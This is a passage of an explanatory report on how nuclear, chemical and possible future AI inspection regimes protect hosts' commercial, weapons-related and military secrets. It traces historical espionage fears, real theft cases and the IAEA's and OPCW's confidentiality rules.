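# Protecting commercial secrets during nuclear, chemical and AI inspections

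## What inspectors check and what their hosts want to keep secret

International inspectors visit factories, laboratories and military sites to check whether states are keeping the treaties they have joined. Two bodies do most of this work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that nobody makes or keeps chemical weapons. Many of the sites they visit are civilian plants with commercial competitors. The inspectorate (the body that sends the inspectors) has to see enough to judge whether the state is complying, while the host (the state and the company that operates the site) would prefer to show it nothing more.

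A uranium enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Plants usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, tall thin cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them in chains. An operator can get weapons material out of a fuel plant by rearranging the chains or feeding the product through them again.

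An inspector at Almelo in the Netherlands, where the British-Dutch-German company Urenco runs a centrifuge enrichment plant, needs to know how much uranium goes in, how much comes out and how enriched it is. Urenco's rivals, including Russia's Rosatom, would like to know what the rotor is made of, how fast it spins and how its bearings last for years. Those details determine how much separation each machine does and how much electricity it uses, and so what enrichment costs the company. The inspector has little need for them but still has to enter the hall where the machines stand, because somebody might have re-piped a chain of them.

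### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA's Statute came into force in 1957 and gave the agency the tasks of spreading the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checking that nobody used its help for military purposes. These checks are called safeguards. Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the agency, defines them in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go into weapons.

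Most of the legal authority for safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those other members to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that the state then accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in all its peaceful nuclear activities, and that the agency has both the right and the obligation to apply them. The exclusive purpose of these safeguards is to verify that the material is not used in nuclear explosives. That limit matters to a company like Urenco because the agreement gives inspectors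 no general right to study how its machines work.

The state first sets up a national system of accounts for nuclear material, reports what it holds and where, and hands over design information on each facility. Inspectors then check what the state has provided. *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, describes three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections test the state's initial report and any changes since. Routine inspections, with or without notice, test the yearly declarations that follow. Special inspections are rarer and happen when the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate for its job. Inspectors also carry out design information verification, which is separate from these inspections. They compare the design information with what they observe in the plant, to confirm that the description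 is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the facility.

Design information verification brings inspectors closest to the machinery, and so to commercial secrets (information whose value to its owner depends on competitors not having it). The IAEA addressed this problem before the NPT existed, in its 1965 safeguards system, which is reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The system allows the agency to review a plant's design only to make sure that safeguards can work there, and to request only the minimum information needed for that review. Inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff to carry out any particular operation. The system also includes a duty to protect commercial and industrial secrets, a forerunner of the secrecy clauses in later agreements.

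A system that starts from the state's own declaration can miss what the state leaves out. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive agreement in force, had been running a large undeclared enrichment programme. The IAEA's main legal response was the 1997 model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state may add to its comprehensive one. According to the IAEA guidance, a state with a Protocol must also report on mines, development plans, exports of specified equipment, research that involves no nuclear material, and certain manufacturing activities, including making centrifuge rotors. Inspectors can follow up with visits known as complementary access.

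This made commercial secrecy a bigger concern. A workshop that builds centrifuges may hold no uranium, so an inspector there has no material to weigh or sample, and little to look at except the product and how the company makes it.

By 30 June 2025 the IAEA (2025) had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, and Madden gives 192 a year later. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field during 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities", such as university laboratories that hold small amounts of nuclear material. That averages a little over two per location, though a large enrichment plant gets far more attention than a small laboratory. The figure for 2025 was nearly 3,000, according to a video that the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards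 symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The article also lists nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. Cameras and seals monitor sites while no inspector is present, but a camera that points the wrong way can record a trade secret.

The resulting assurance is much stronger for some countries than for others. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the agency's report for 2025, puts the number of states with a "broader conclusion" at 75. This is the agency's highest grade, and it means that inspectors found no sign of diverted material or of undeclared material or activities. The agency is still evaluating another 63 states that have both agreements in force. For Iran, it could draw no conclusion in 2025 about material that the country had earlier declared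 at several facilities. The European Union blames Iran's persistent lack of cooperation, and trade secrets had little to do with it. But any limit on access carries a milder form of the same risk, because inspectors who see too little can't report that all is well.

### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, lists the four non-members: Israel, which signed but did not ratify, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which never signed. Members have destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023. Old and abandoned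 munitions still turn up, but much of the inspectors' regular work is now monitoring industry.

The chemical industry is hard to monitor because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have legitimate uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used to make weapons but also have legitimate uses, though not in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is one reaction step away from mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that companies produce in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Beyond the schedules, states must declare other chemical plants that might be capable of making weapons-related material.

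The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates its members' duty to submit declarations every year. Routine industry inspections then check whether the declarations are accurate. By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 of these inspections in more than 80 states, or roughly 170 a year since 1997. The secrets that hosts want to protect differ from plant to plant. A pesticide maker will probably not mind if an inspector learns that it buys phosgene, which its declaration may show anyway, but it will very much want to keep secret its catalyst, operating temperature, yield and customers. American rules for these inspections call such facts confidential business information.

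Routine visits go to declared sites, and a state that is cheating is unlikely to declare the site where it does so. In Syria, for example, the OPCW verified the destruction of everything the government had declared, more than 1,300 tons, but could never confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. It later documented repeated chemical attacks in the country and traced some of them to the Syrian armed forces.

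To address such suspicions, the Convention lets one member state request a challenge inspection, at short notice, on the territory of another. The challenged state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing committee of member states, can stop the inspection. The request may name an undeclared site, so inspectors could in principle arrive at a drug company's research wing or an air base. The Convention therefore provides for managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive material that is irrelevant to the inspection. As of late 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW's experience of them comes from exercises.

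### Three kinds of secret

A host that asks inspectors to stay away from something may be protecting any of three things, which discussions of inspection often conflate.

Commercial secrets are the simplest kind. A catalyst that raises a pesticide maker's yield by a few per cent is worth money while competitors lack it. If the secret leaks, the owner loses money, but the public is no less safe. The owner can choose to reveal it or accept compensation for its loss.

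Knowledge that would help others build weapons differs from a commercial secret because a leak harms third parties. A method for keeping a nerve agent stable in storage might have no market value, but letting a visitor copy it would be reckless even if the owner consented. A promise of confidentiality also helps less than it would with a catalyst, since an inspectorate recruits from many countries and damages can't undo even a single breach. The host should keep this knowledge from the inspectors as well.

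A state's military secrets protect its armed forces. During a challenge inspection, inspectors searching an air base hangar for chemical bombs might see an aircraft with a new radar-absorbing coating. The coating would not help anyone make a chemical weapon, but an adversary's air force would value a close look at it.

A centrifuge design can be a commercial secret, weapons knowledge and a military secret at once. Urenco's designs are commercial assets that can also help a state make nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor on the Urenco project, took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bomb. His network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A centrifuge's performance is also a military matter where the military has a stake in the machine. Brazil's navy, for example,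 developed the country's centrifuges as part of its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, and the civilian fuel plant at Resende uses them. In a state with nuclear weapons, an outsider who knew the output of each centrifuge and the number of machines could estimate how much bomb material the state can make.

The distinction matters in negotiations because the two kinds of secret need different protection. A binding duty of secrecy on the inspectors may satisfy a company that worries about a competitor, but it won't satisfy anyone who worries about another Khan. For that risk, it is safer to arrange the inspection so that the inspector never sees the design. The distinction also matters because a host that is cheating can claim commercial confidentiality too, and an inspector who is refused access has no immediate way to tell whether the claim is honest.

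### What an AI inspector would meet

Researchers and some AI executives have proposed international inspections of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. No treaty provides for such inspections, and no inspectorate exists to carry them out.

The nearest counterpart to the enrichment plant would be a data centre full of AI chips. These chips do vast numbers of simple calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. A developer needs thousands of them, often tens of thousands, for a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. For a language model, the run begins with a huge set of more or less random numbers. The chips use these numbers to predict the next word in a passage of text, compare the prediction with the real word, and adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this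 across trillions of words, for weeks or months. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks, such as writing a program that runs, and adjusts the numbers to make success more likely.

The numbers left at the end of training are called weights, and they make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Copying is also physically easy, because a trillion weights at two bytes each fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. Khan's designs were useless until Pakistan had found the special steels, built the machines and learned to keep them spinning, whereas a thief with a set of weights needs only enough chips to run them. The weights are mainly a commercial secret, but they also fall under the other two headings if the model can give real help with building a weapon or if an army relies on it.

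An algorithmic secret is closer to the centrifuge design. It is undisclosed knowledge of how to build or train a model well, such as the architecture (how the model's calculations are arranged), the proportions of code, prose and mathematics in the training data, or the method for the later stages of training. A rival who learns it still has to obtain chips and train a model, but gets a better model for the same money. Some algorithmic secrets are short enough for an inspector to memorize, so searching inspectors for storage drives as they leave would not protect them.

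## The fear that inspectors will steal industrial secrets

Companies and governments have long objected that international inspectors could act as industrial spies. The objection holds only if four things are true. Inspectors must see something of commercial value. They must be able to understand it and take it away in a notebook, in a sample or in their heads. It must then reach a competitor of the owner. Finally, the owner's loss must outweigh what the inspection achieves, since a modest loss might be acceptable if the inspection shows that a neighbouring country isn't building a bomb.

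People who argue that inspectors will steal industrial secrets tend to dwell on how valuable the secrets are, which is usually the easiest part of the argument to establish. Even if a secret is valuable, the argument can fail, because an inspector may see a machine without learning how to build one, or learn something that no competitor can use.

### West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

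Governments worried about espionage from the first years of IAEA inspections. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, recalls that many were shocked to learn that foreigners would inspect their most advanced research and industry. They wanted precautions against both industrial and military spying. The agency's Board of Governors therefore required inspectors to be full-time IAEA officials, not people on loan from a government, and decided to approve each appointment itself. Countries that had bought American nuclear equipment were inspected by the United States. When it decided in the 1960s to hand these inspections to the IAEA, every partner except Japan objected strenuously at first. They knew the American inspectors, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile state.

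The NPT turned this unease into a public dispute because it would bring inspectors into the civilian plants of every member except the nuclear-weapon states. West Germany had a good deal to protect, since its companies were starting to compete with American firms for reactor orders and it was developing centrifuges with the Netherlands.

Hughes (1967), the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, described the resulting debate to the US secretary of state in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. He wrote on 1 March, a few weeks after the American embassy in Bonn had called the debate "raging". The critics who feared espionage included various scientists and two members of parliament from the governing Christian Democratic parties, Erik Blumenfeld and a colleague named Guttenberg. They expected inspectors from communist countries to use their visits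 to collect West German nuclear technology. Werner Marx, a defence specialist in the same camp, thought the Soviet Union could also hamper German research by claiming that civilian projects were secretly meant for weapons.

Elsewhere in Western Europe, people feared commercial espionage by inspectors from the nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and Britain, which were allies but also sold reactors and fuel. British officials met these fears in Bonn, Brussels, The Hague, Luxembourg, Paris and Rome in 1967, according to a note published with a British diplomat's letter, Thomson (1966), in *German Views on Non-Proliferation* by the Wilson Center, an American research institute. For companies, spying by these allies was arguably the more serious danger, since an American manufacturer could use a German improvement to win an order that a Soviet ministry would never have bid for.

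Western officials replied that a country could refuse any particular inspector, so West Germany would not have to admit a Soviet citizen. They also said that inspection procedures did not permit industrial espionage, though this only denied the point in dispute. Another proposal was that Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, could do the inspecting for a transition period. Euratom already inspected civilian plants in its six member countries, including West Germany, and its inspectors came from those countries. Some officials suggested joint inspections by Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to an account released by the U.S. Department of State, American negotiators were still telling their Soviet counterparts in August 1967 that the treaty had to leave room for Euratom and that a transition period was essential. American officials also told the West Germans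 that the Soviet Union would not object to dropping the safeguards article altogether, but this would have removed the means of detecting cheating as well as the inspectors.

A government had the right to refuse any inspector, but it had to know whom to refuse. Scientists from other countries who had trained in the Soviet Union were harder to identify than Soviet citizens, and by 1968 West German diplomats were complaining that the Soviet Union was already training scientists from non-nuclear countries to become IAEA inspectors. A government that keeps refusing inspectors also starts to look as though it has something to hide.

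Hughes called the economic and scientific objections specific and compelling, "at least to their proponents", but he thought the opposition had more to do with psychological, political and military concerns than with espionage. Many West Germans suspected a deal between Washington and Moscow at their expense and resented the prospect of permanent inferiority to Britain and France. Some wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force. The embassy suspected that certain critics did not want to rule out a German bomb some day. Hughes agreed, but noted that none of them had shown any sign of wanting a weapons programme at the time.

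Thomson's letter supports him. In October 1966 the head of the West German foreign ministry's planning staff told Thomson his government's two conditions for accepting a treaty, and did not mention inspectors. The treaty had to permit joint nuclear defence arrangements, and the parties had to solve a diplomatic problem over East Germany's status.

But the fear was at least partly real. *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1968), an Australian record of talks in New York, describes a disagreement about it between two members of the West German delegation. Ambassador Swidbert Schnippenkötter, whom a visitor to Canberra had described as a determined opponent of the treaty, said that industrial espionage was no longer an issue. His colleague Rolf Ramisch replied that German industry still considered it a major concern in plants that made or processed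 nuclear fuel, and that some American companies agreed. If the worry had been only a debating point, Schnippenkötter would probably have kept raising it. Ramisch, who did insist on it, gave a technical reason.

One reason for the fear was that small changes to nuclear fuel can matter a great deal commercially over the long term. A power station burns fuel for decades, so a manufacturer that finds a slightly better enrichment level or pellet design can sell it for years. It is also hard to inspect a fuel plant without learning its secrets, because the inspector has to measure how much uranium is present and how enriched it is, and the company may want to hide these figures. At an enrichment plant, by contrast, the inspector can track the uranium without knowing how a centrifuge rotor works. The argument that inspectors see something valuable is therefore strongest for plants where the figures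 they must check under the treaty are ones the company wants to keep secret.

West Germany signed the NPT on 28 November 1969, after an election brought in a new government under Willy Brandt. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, some opponents had earlier chosen not to reject the treaty outright but to ask what a "good NPT" would look like, implying that nobody could ever achieve one. In any negotiation over secrecy, a company that wants better protection and an official who wants no inspection at all can make the same demands, and negotiators can tell them apart only by meeting those demands.

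The IAEA met many of these demands. According to Fischer, the Euratom countries first proposed that Euratom itself apply the safeguards while the IAEA made spot checks. The IAEA refused. Under the agreement signed in April 1973, both bodies inspect, but Euratom's inspectors spend more working days at each plant. The Euratom countries also secured limits on where IAEA inspectors could go on routine visits. Japan held out for similar terms and got them, on condition that it built a national inspection system as effective and independent as Euratom's. IAEA negotiators maintained that the reasons for the special arrangements were purely technical and organisational. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction" and says the agency needed the arrangements to get West Germany and Japan to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany did so in May 1975.

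At Euratom's founding in the 1950s, critics warned that regional inspection would amount to self-inspection and encourage other regions to evade international checks. A case study by ODI, a British think tank, concludes that Euratom kept IAEA safeguards out of Western Europe until 1978. In response, the Soviet Union and its allies kept international inspectors out of their own territory. The lack of IAEA safeguards also meant that for two decades the Soviet Union had no chance to check West Germany, the country it most distrusted. A familiar inspector reassures the host partly because the two are on friendly terms, but that friendliness makes the inspector less reassuring to the host's adversaries.

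### Johnson's offer to accept the same inspectors

West Germany also complained of a disadvantage that no choice of inspector could fix. If inspectors learned anything valuable, they would learn it from German and Japanese plants, while American plants stayed closed. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson tried to remove this disadvantage. He announced that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance." The offer covered both private companies and government sites. It included fuel fabrication, which Ramisch would identify a few months later as the focus of the German worry. Officials in Washington said the offer would open more than 80 reactors to inspection.

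When President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to approve the arrangement a decade later, he explained that Johnson had wanted to show that safeguards would not put any nation at a commercial disadvantage (Carter, 1978, *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards*). The reasoning is sound but limited, because a company that loses secrets at the same rate as its competitors does not fall behind them but is still worse off than before. By opening American companies' plants to foreign inspectors, the government also gave some evidence that it did not expect the inspectors to steal secrets.

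The American offer had limited effect for two reasons. The German critics most feared communist inspectors, and the Soviet Union made no similar offer at the time. The IAEA also had little reason to take up the American offer. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) describes the use of safeguards in nuclear-weapon states as extremely limited for nearly half a century. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so an inspector who confirmed that a reactor in Ohio was civilian would learn almost nothing useful, at the same cost as an inspection in a country where the finding mattered. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that safeguards on all nuclear material in the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 days of inspectors' work a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA was then using worldwide.

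In 2013, countries without nuclear weapons were still asking for wider inspections in countries that had them, for the same reasons of fairness as in the 1960s. A nuclear-armed country's promise to accept inspection equalises the commercial risk only if inspectors actually come, and an inspectorate with a fixed budget will send them where it expects to learn most.

### Who has actually stolen secrets

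There seems to be no documented case of an IAEA inspector stealing a company's commercial secret. The same may be true of OPCW inspectors, though this is less certain. (People inside the OPCW have leaked its internal documents, but that is a different offence.) Given how many inspections the two bodies have carried out, the apparent lack of cases is some evidence that such theft is rare.

The clean record does not prove that inspectors have stolen nothing, because a careful thief leaves no trace and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to publicize it. Inspectors have also worked under restrictions that the hosts demanded because they feared espionage. The record is therefore evidence that restricted inspection has been fairly safe, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if inspectors could go wherever they liked.

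People the industry had hired committed the best-known thefts of centrifuge technology. A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who took Urenco's designs to Pakistan, had access to secret documents through his work. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German engineer, worked for a company that developed centrifuges for Urenco's German partner. He sold centrifuge designs and components to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, and a German court convicted him of treason in 1999.

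Both men had more time and access than an inspector usually gets. An employee can spend months with the drawings, ask colleagues why they abandoned an earlier design, and find out which suppliers make the parts. An inspector walks through the plant with an escort for a few hours or days and sees the finished machine, usually from the outside. An inspector can still learn something this way, and Brazil later hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, arguing that their appearance alone would reveal too much. But a centrifuge depends on the exact composition of its metals and on tolerances that nobody can judge by eye, so an inspector skilled enough to notice an improvement may still be unable to reproduce it.

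*Insider Threats* (Hobbs and Moran, 2015) describes malicious insiders as arguably the greatest threat to nuclear materials, systems and information, because their authorised access takes them past protections that an outsider would have to defeat. An inspector is also a kind of insider, with authorised access and some technical knowledge, but differs from an employee in how long that access lasts and what it covers. The more an inspection resembles employment, with long stays and access to working documents, the less the good record of inspectors who came for a few days can reassure a host.

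The stolen information also has to reach a competitor. This was easy for Khan and Schaab, because a government wanted what they had and would reward them for it. A dishonest inspector could also look for a buyer, or could take the information to an employer at home. Inspectors often come from their countries' nuclear or chemical sectors and may return there after a few years. An inspector who then uses a detail remembered from a visit ten years ago may not even think of it as theft, which makes this route harder to police than the removal of documents.

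### Spying on behalf of governments

Inspections have served as cover for espionage at least once, but the spies were after military secrets. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq lied to the commission for years and hid an entire biological weapons programme until 1995. The inspectors therefore came to depend on intelligence from governments, and many inspectors were government experts on loan.

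Iraq repeatedly accused inspectors from the UN Special Commission of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military and security communications, partly with equipment hidden in the commission's monitoring system. Richard Butler, the commission's head, denied that it had spied for anyone. Rolf Ekéus, who had run it until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes.

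Iraq's complaint was partly true, but Iraq also used it to obstruct inspectors who were looking for real weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. When the Security Council set up a successor a year later, it made the inspectors employees of the United Nations. The IAEA's governors had adopted much the same rule for their own inspectors in the early 1960s. The rule does not stop an inspector from working for an intelligence service, but it means his salary and next posting no longer come from a government with an interest in what he finds.

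Iran has made similar accusations against the IAEA. In 2019 guards stopped an inspector at the entrance to an Iranian nuclear plant and said that she was carrying suspicious material. According to Press TV (2019), an Iranian state broadcaster, the head of the country's atomic energy organisation called the incident "industrial sabotage", though nobody claimed that she had taken an industrial secret. He said that her explanations had not been convincing, but that Iran could not hold her because she had diplomatic immunity. The IAEA disputed Iran's account and protested that Iran had temporarily prevented her from leaving the country.

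In 2025 Iran accused the IAEA of giving confidential material to Israel and so helping it kill Iranian nuclear scientists. At the end of May that year, the IAEA reported that Iran had been collecting and analysing the agency's highly confidential documents, and said this raised serious concerns about Iran's cooperation. Two weeks later Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. In September 2026 Iran claimed that breaches at the IAEA had exposed information later used to sabotage plants under safeguards, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from the state news agency IRNA.

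Outsiders can hardly test these claims. Israel had other sources, since its agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Information from inspections can also reach a hostile government without any spy among the inspectors. Israel is a member of the IAEA, which sends its reports on Iran to member states, and journalists regularly obtain them from there. A company in an ordinary commercial dispute faces a smaller version of the same risk, because an inspector's written findings may be passed on to others.

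A host that fears air strikes will also value information differently, because the position of a building or the thickness of a roof would be very useful to an air force but of little use to a competitor. Iran's complaints are therefore weak evidence of whether inspectors steal industrial secrets, although a government can easily present one fear as the other.

### When companies accept the risk

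American chemical companies had to consider whether the loss outweighed the gain in 1997, when the Senate was deciding whether to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an advisory written that year by the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro, lists the loss of trade secrets first among clients' worries, ahead of legal penalties, trade restrictions and the cost of compliance. The convention would affect many companies that did not make poisons. The US government expected about 1,000 firms to handle declarable amounts of Schedule 3 chemicals and about 3,000 more to make other relevant chemicals. Even a manufacturer of ballpoint pens might have to report an ink solvent.

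The lawyers thought that a company whose secret leaked would struggle to recover its loss. American law generally restricts suits against the government and its agents, and the other routes, such as claiming that the government had taken private property without compensation, were expensive and unlikely to cover the full loss. To help, the Senate had added a condition that would withhold American funding from the OPCW unless the organisation waived the immunity of any individual who misused a company's information. This might deter the OPCW from protecting a thief, but it would not make the information secret again. Another condition forbids inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

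Some of the danger came from the US government. Companies had to file their declarations with American agencies, and a competitor could request those documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. The act has an exception for trade secrets, but the advisory warned that agencies could choose whether to use it. It also told companies to keep federal environmental and workplace-safety inspectors from joining the international team. A plant manager might reasonably have feared a government fine more than the international inspectors.

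Despite all this, the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported ratification. It represented the large producers and had spent years advising the treaty's negotiators and helping to test inspection procedures in working plants. Its members therefore knew roughly what inspectors would ask for and had helped to write the protections. They also had a financial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade with countries that do not join. According to the advisory, member countries could sell Schedule 2 chemicals only to one another after three years. The association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Many producers also wanted the public not to associate them with poison gas.

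Opponents answered that small firms, unlike the large producers, could not afford lawyers and escorts, and that determined cheats would stay outside the treaty or hide their work. The first point has some merit, since preparing for an inspection costs a small company more relative to its size. But the chance of a visit was low. Inspectors could visit no more than 20 Schedule 3 sites in any one country in a year, and the law firm called the risk for a particular site remote. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April.

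American drug companies came to a different conclusion about the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have created one, with declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the trade association of the large drug makers, was prepared to accept investigations under strict protections where there was evidence of a violation, but it objected to routine visits to companies that were not under suspicion.

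The companies had reasons to fear theft that chemical manufacturers mostly lacked. A drug maker may have spent ten years on a product it has not yet sold, and its production process may depend on a microbe it bred for the purpose. A trace of that microbe on a swab or a glove could be enough to grow more, just as one stolen copy of an AI model's weights is enough to make others. The argument that a visitor could carry off the secret is therefore much stronger for microbes and model weights than for a centrifuge.

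Biological inspections were also expected to achieve less. A vaccine plant already has most of the equipment needed to make a biological weapon, and a cheat can destroy a small culture before inspectors arrive and grow a new one after they leave. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator said the text would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Supporters, including European governments, thought that visits would at least make cheating harder and riskier, and that the draft protected companies well enough.

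The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, but it is hard to say how much the drug companies' objections had to do with that. The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that it had been running classified research on defences against germ weapons, including the construction of a model germ factory. As in West Germany, officials and companies had separate reasons to resist inspectors, and commercial secrecy was easier to discuss in public. The chemical and drug trade associations had similar fears about inspections, but chemical producers expected to lose export markets without a treaty, and they had helped to design its inspections. Drug makers faced no such loss and doubted that visits would find anything.

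## The inspectorates' duty of secrecy

The oldest protection for hosts is a legal duty on inspectors not to reveal what they learn. The inspector still sees the secret, so the protection depends on who the inspectors are, whom they may tell, and what happens to them if they tell anyone else. Both the IAEA and the OPCW impose this duty, but the OPCW has published far more about how it enforces it.

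### The IAEA's rules

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and the staff from disclosing any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. It also forbids them from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency, including their own governments.

*The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), an extended version of the IAEA's 1965 rules, allows an inspector to pass a commercial secret only to the Director General and to staff whom the Director General has authorised because their safeguards work requires it (paragraph 13). This is usually called the need-to-know principle. The IAEA's Statute doesn't settle which colleagues an inspector may tell.

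Safeguards agreements under the NPT follow a 1971 model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 5 obliges the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards only if its Board of Governors decides to and the states concerned agree. It may also give the Board specific information about a state, as far as the agency's work requires. That information can therefore reach the 35 governments on the Board, some of which have nuclear companies of their own. Iran objected to this early. In a note that the IAEA circulated, it recalled its September 2005 letter asking the Director General to protect confidential information "particularly in preparing its report for the Board of Governors".

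Paragraph 8 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs, as the 1965 system did. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, it can also ask inspectors to examine the design on the state's own premises. The drawings then stay in the company's safe, where inspectors can consult them again, and the agency's files in Vienna contain no copy that could be stolen. Analysts at headquarters, however, have only the inspectors' notes to work from.

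An American company that wants this treatment must first persuade the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company must identify the document and give its full reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

Under Paragraph 9, the agency needs a state's consent before it designates an inspector for that country. The state can withdraw its consent later, and the agency must then propose someone else. Western officials offered West Germany this right in answer to its fear of Soviet inspectors. If the Director General thinks a state's repeated refusals are impeding inspections, the case can go to the Board. The Additional Protocol made delay harder, because a state counts as having accepted an inspector unless it rejects them within three months of hearing of the Board's approval.

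A state's right to refuse inspectors protects its secrets, but the state can also use it to weaken an inspection. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The IAEA said this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, and called the withdrawal disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran didn't have to show that any of them had leaked anything. This abuse is hard to prevent without losing the protection, because an honest state that merely distrusts an inspector couldn't use a right that required proof.

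Article 15 of the Additional Protocol adds that the IAEA must maintain a "stringent regime" for confidential information, including principles for handling it, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Staff remain bound after they leave. The agency publishes little about how this works from day to day. McIntosh and Burr report in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, published by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, that even the agency's policy on openness was secret. They obtained the 1996 proposal behind that policy 19 years later, from a source outside the agency. A company that wants to know what the IAEA would do about a leak therefore has to rely largely on what its own government tells it.

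### How the OPCW handles a company's information

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the OPCW's confidentiality rules in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017), which member states first adopted in 1997, gives the details. It defines information very broadly, to include documents, photographs, samples and the dust on a filter, and warns that even an inspector's clothes could carry information out of a plant.

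The state that supplies information decides whether it is confidential and how sensitive it is. If the state supplies unmarked information that looks confidential, the OPCW's Director-General gives it a provisional classification level and asks the state to confirm it. When OPCW staff write a document, the writer proposes a level and the Director-General makes the final decision.

Information is classified at three levels, according to how much harm a leak would do to the state, the company or the Convention. "Restricted" is for information whose disclosure would be prejudicial, such as routine correspondence. "Protected" is for information whose disclosure would cause substantial damage, which might include unpublished details of a production process or an inspection report. "Highly Protected" is for information whose disclosure would cause serious damage, such as process flow diagrams,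 operating data, and a list of customers with the quantities each one buys. Classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a limit or later agrees to lower the level.

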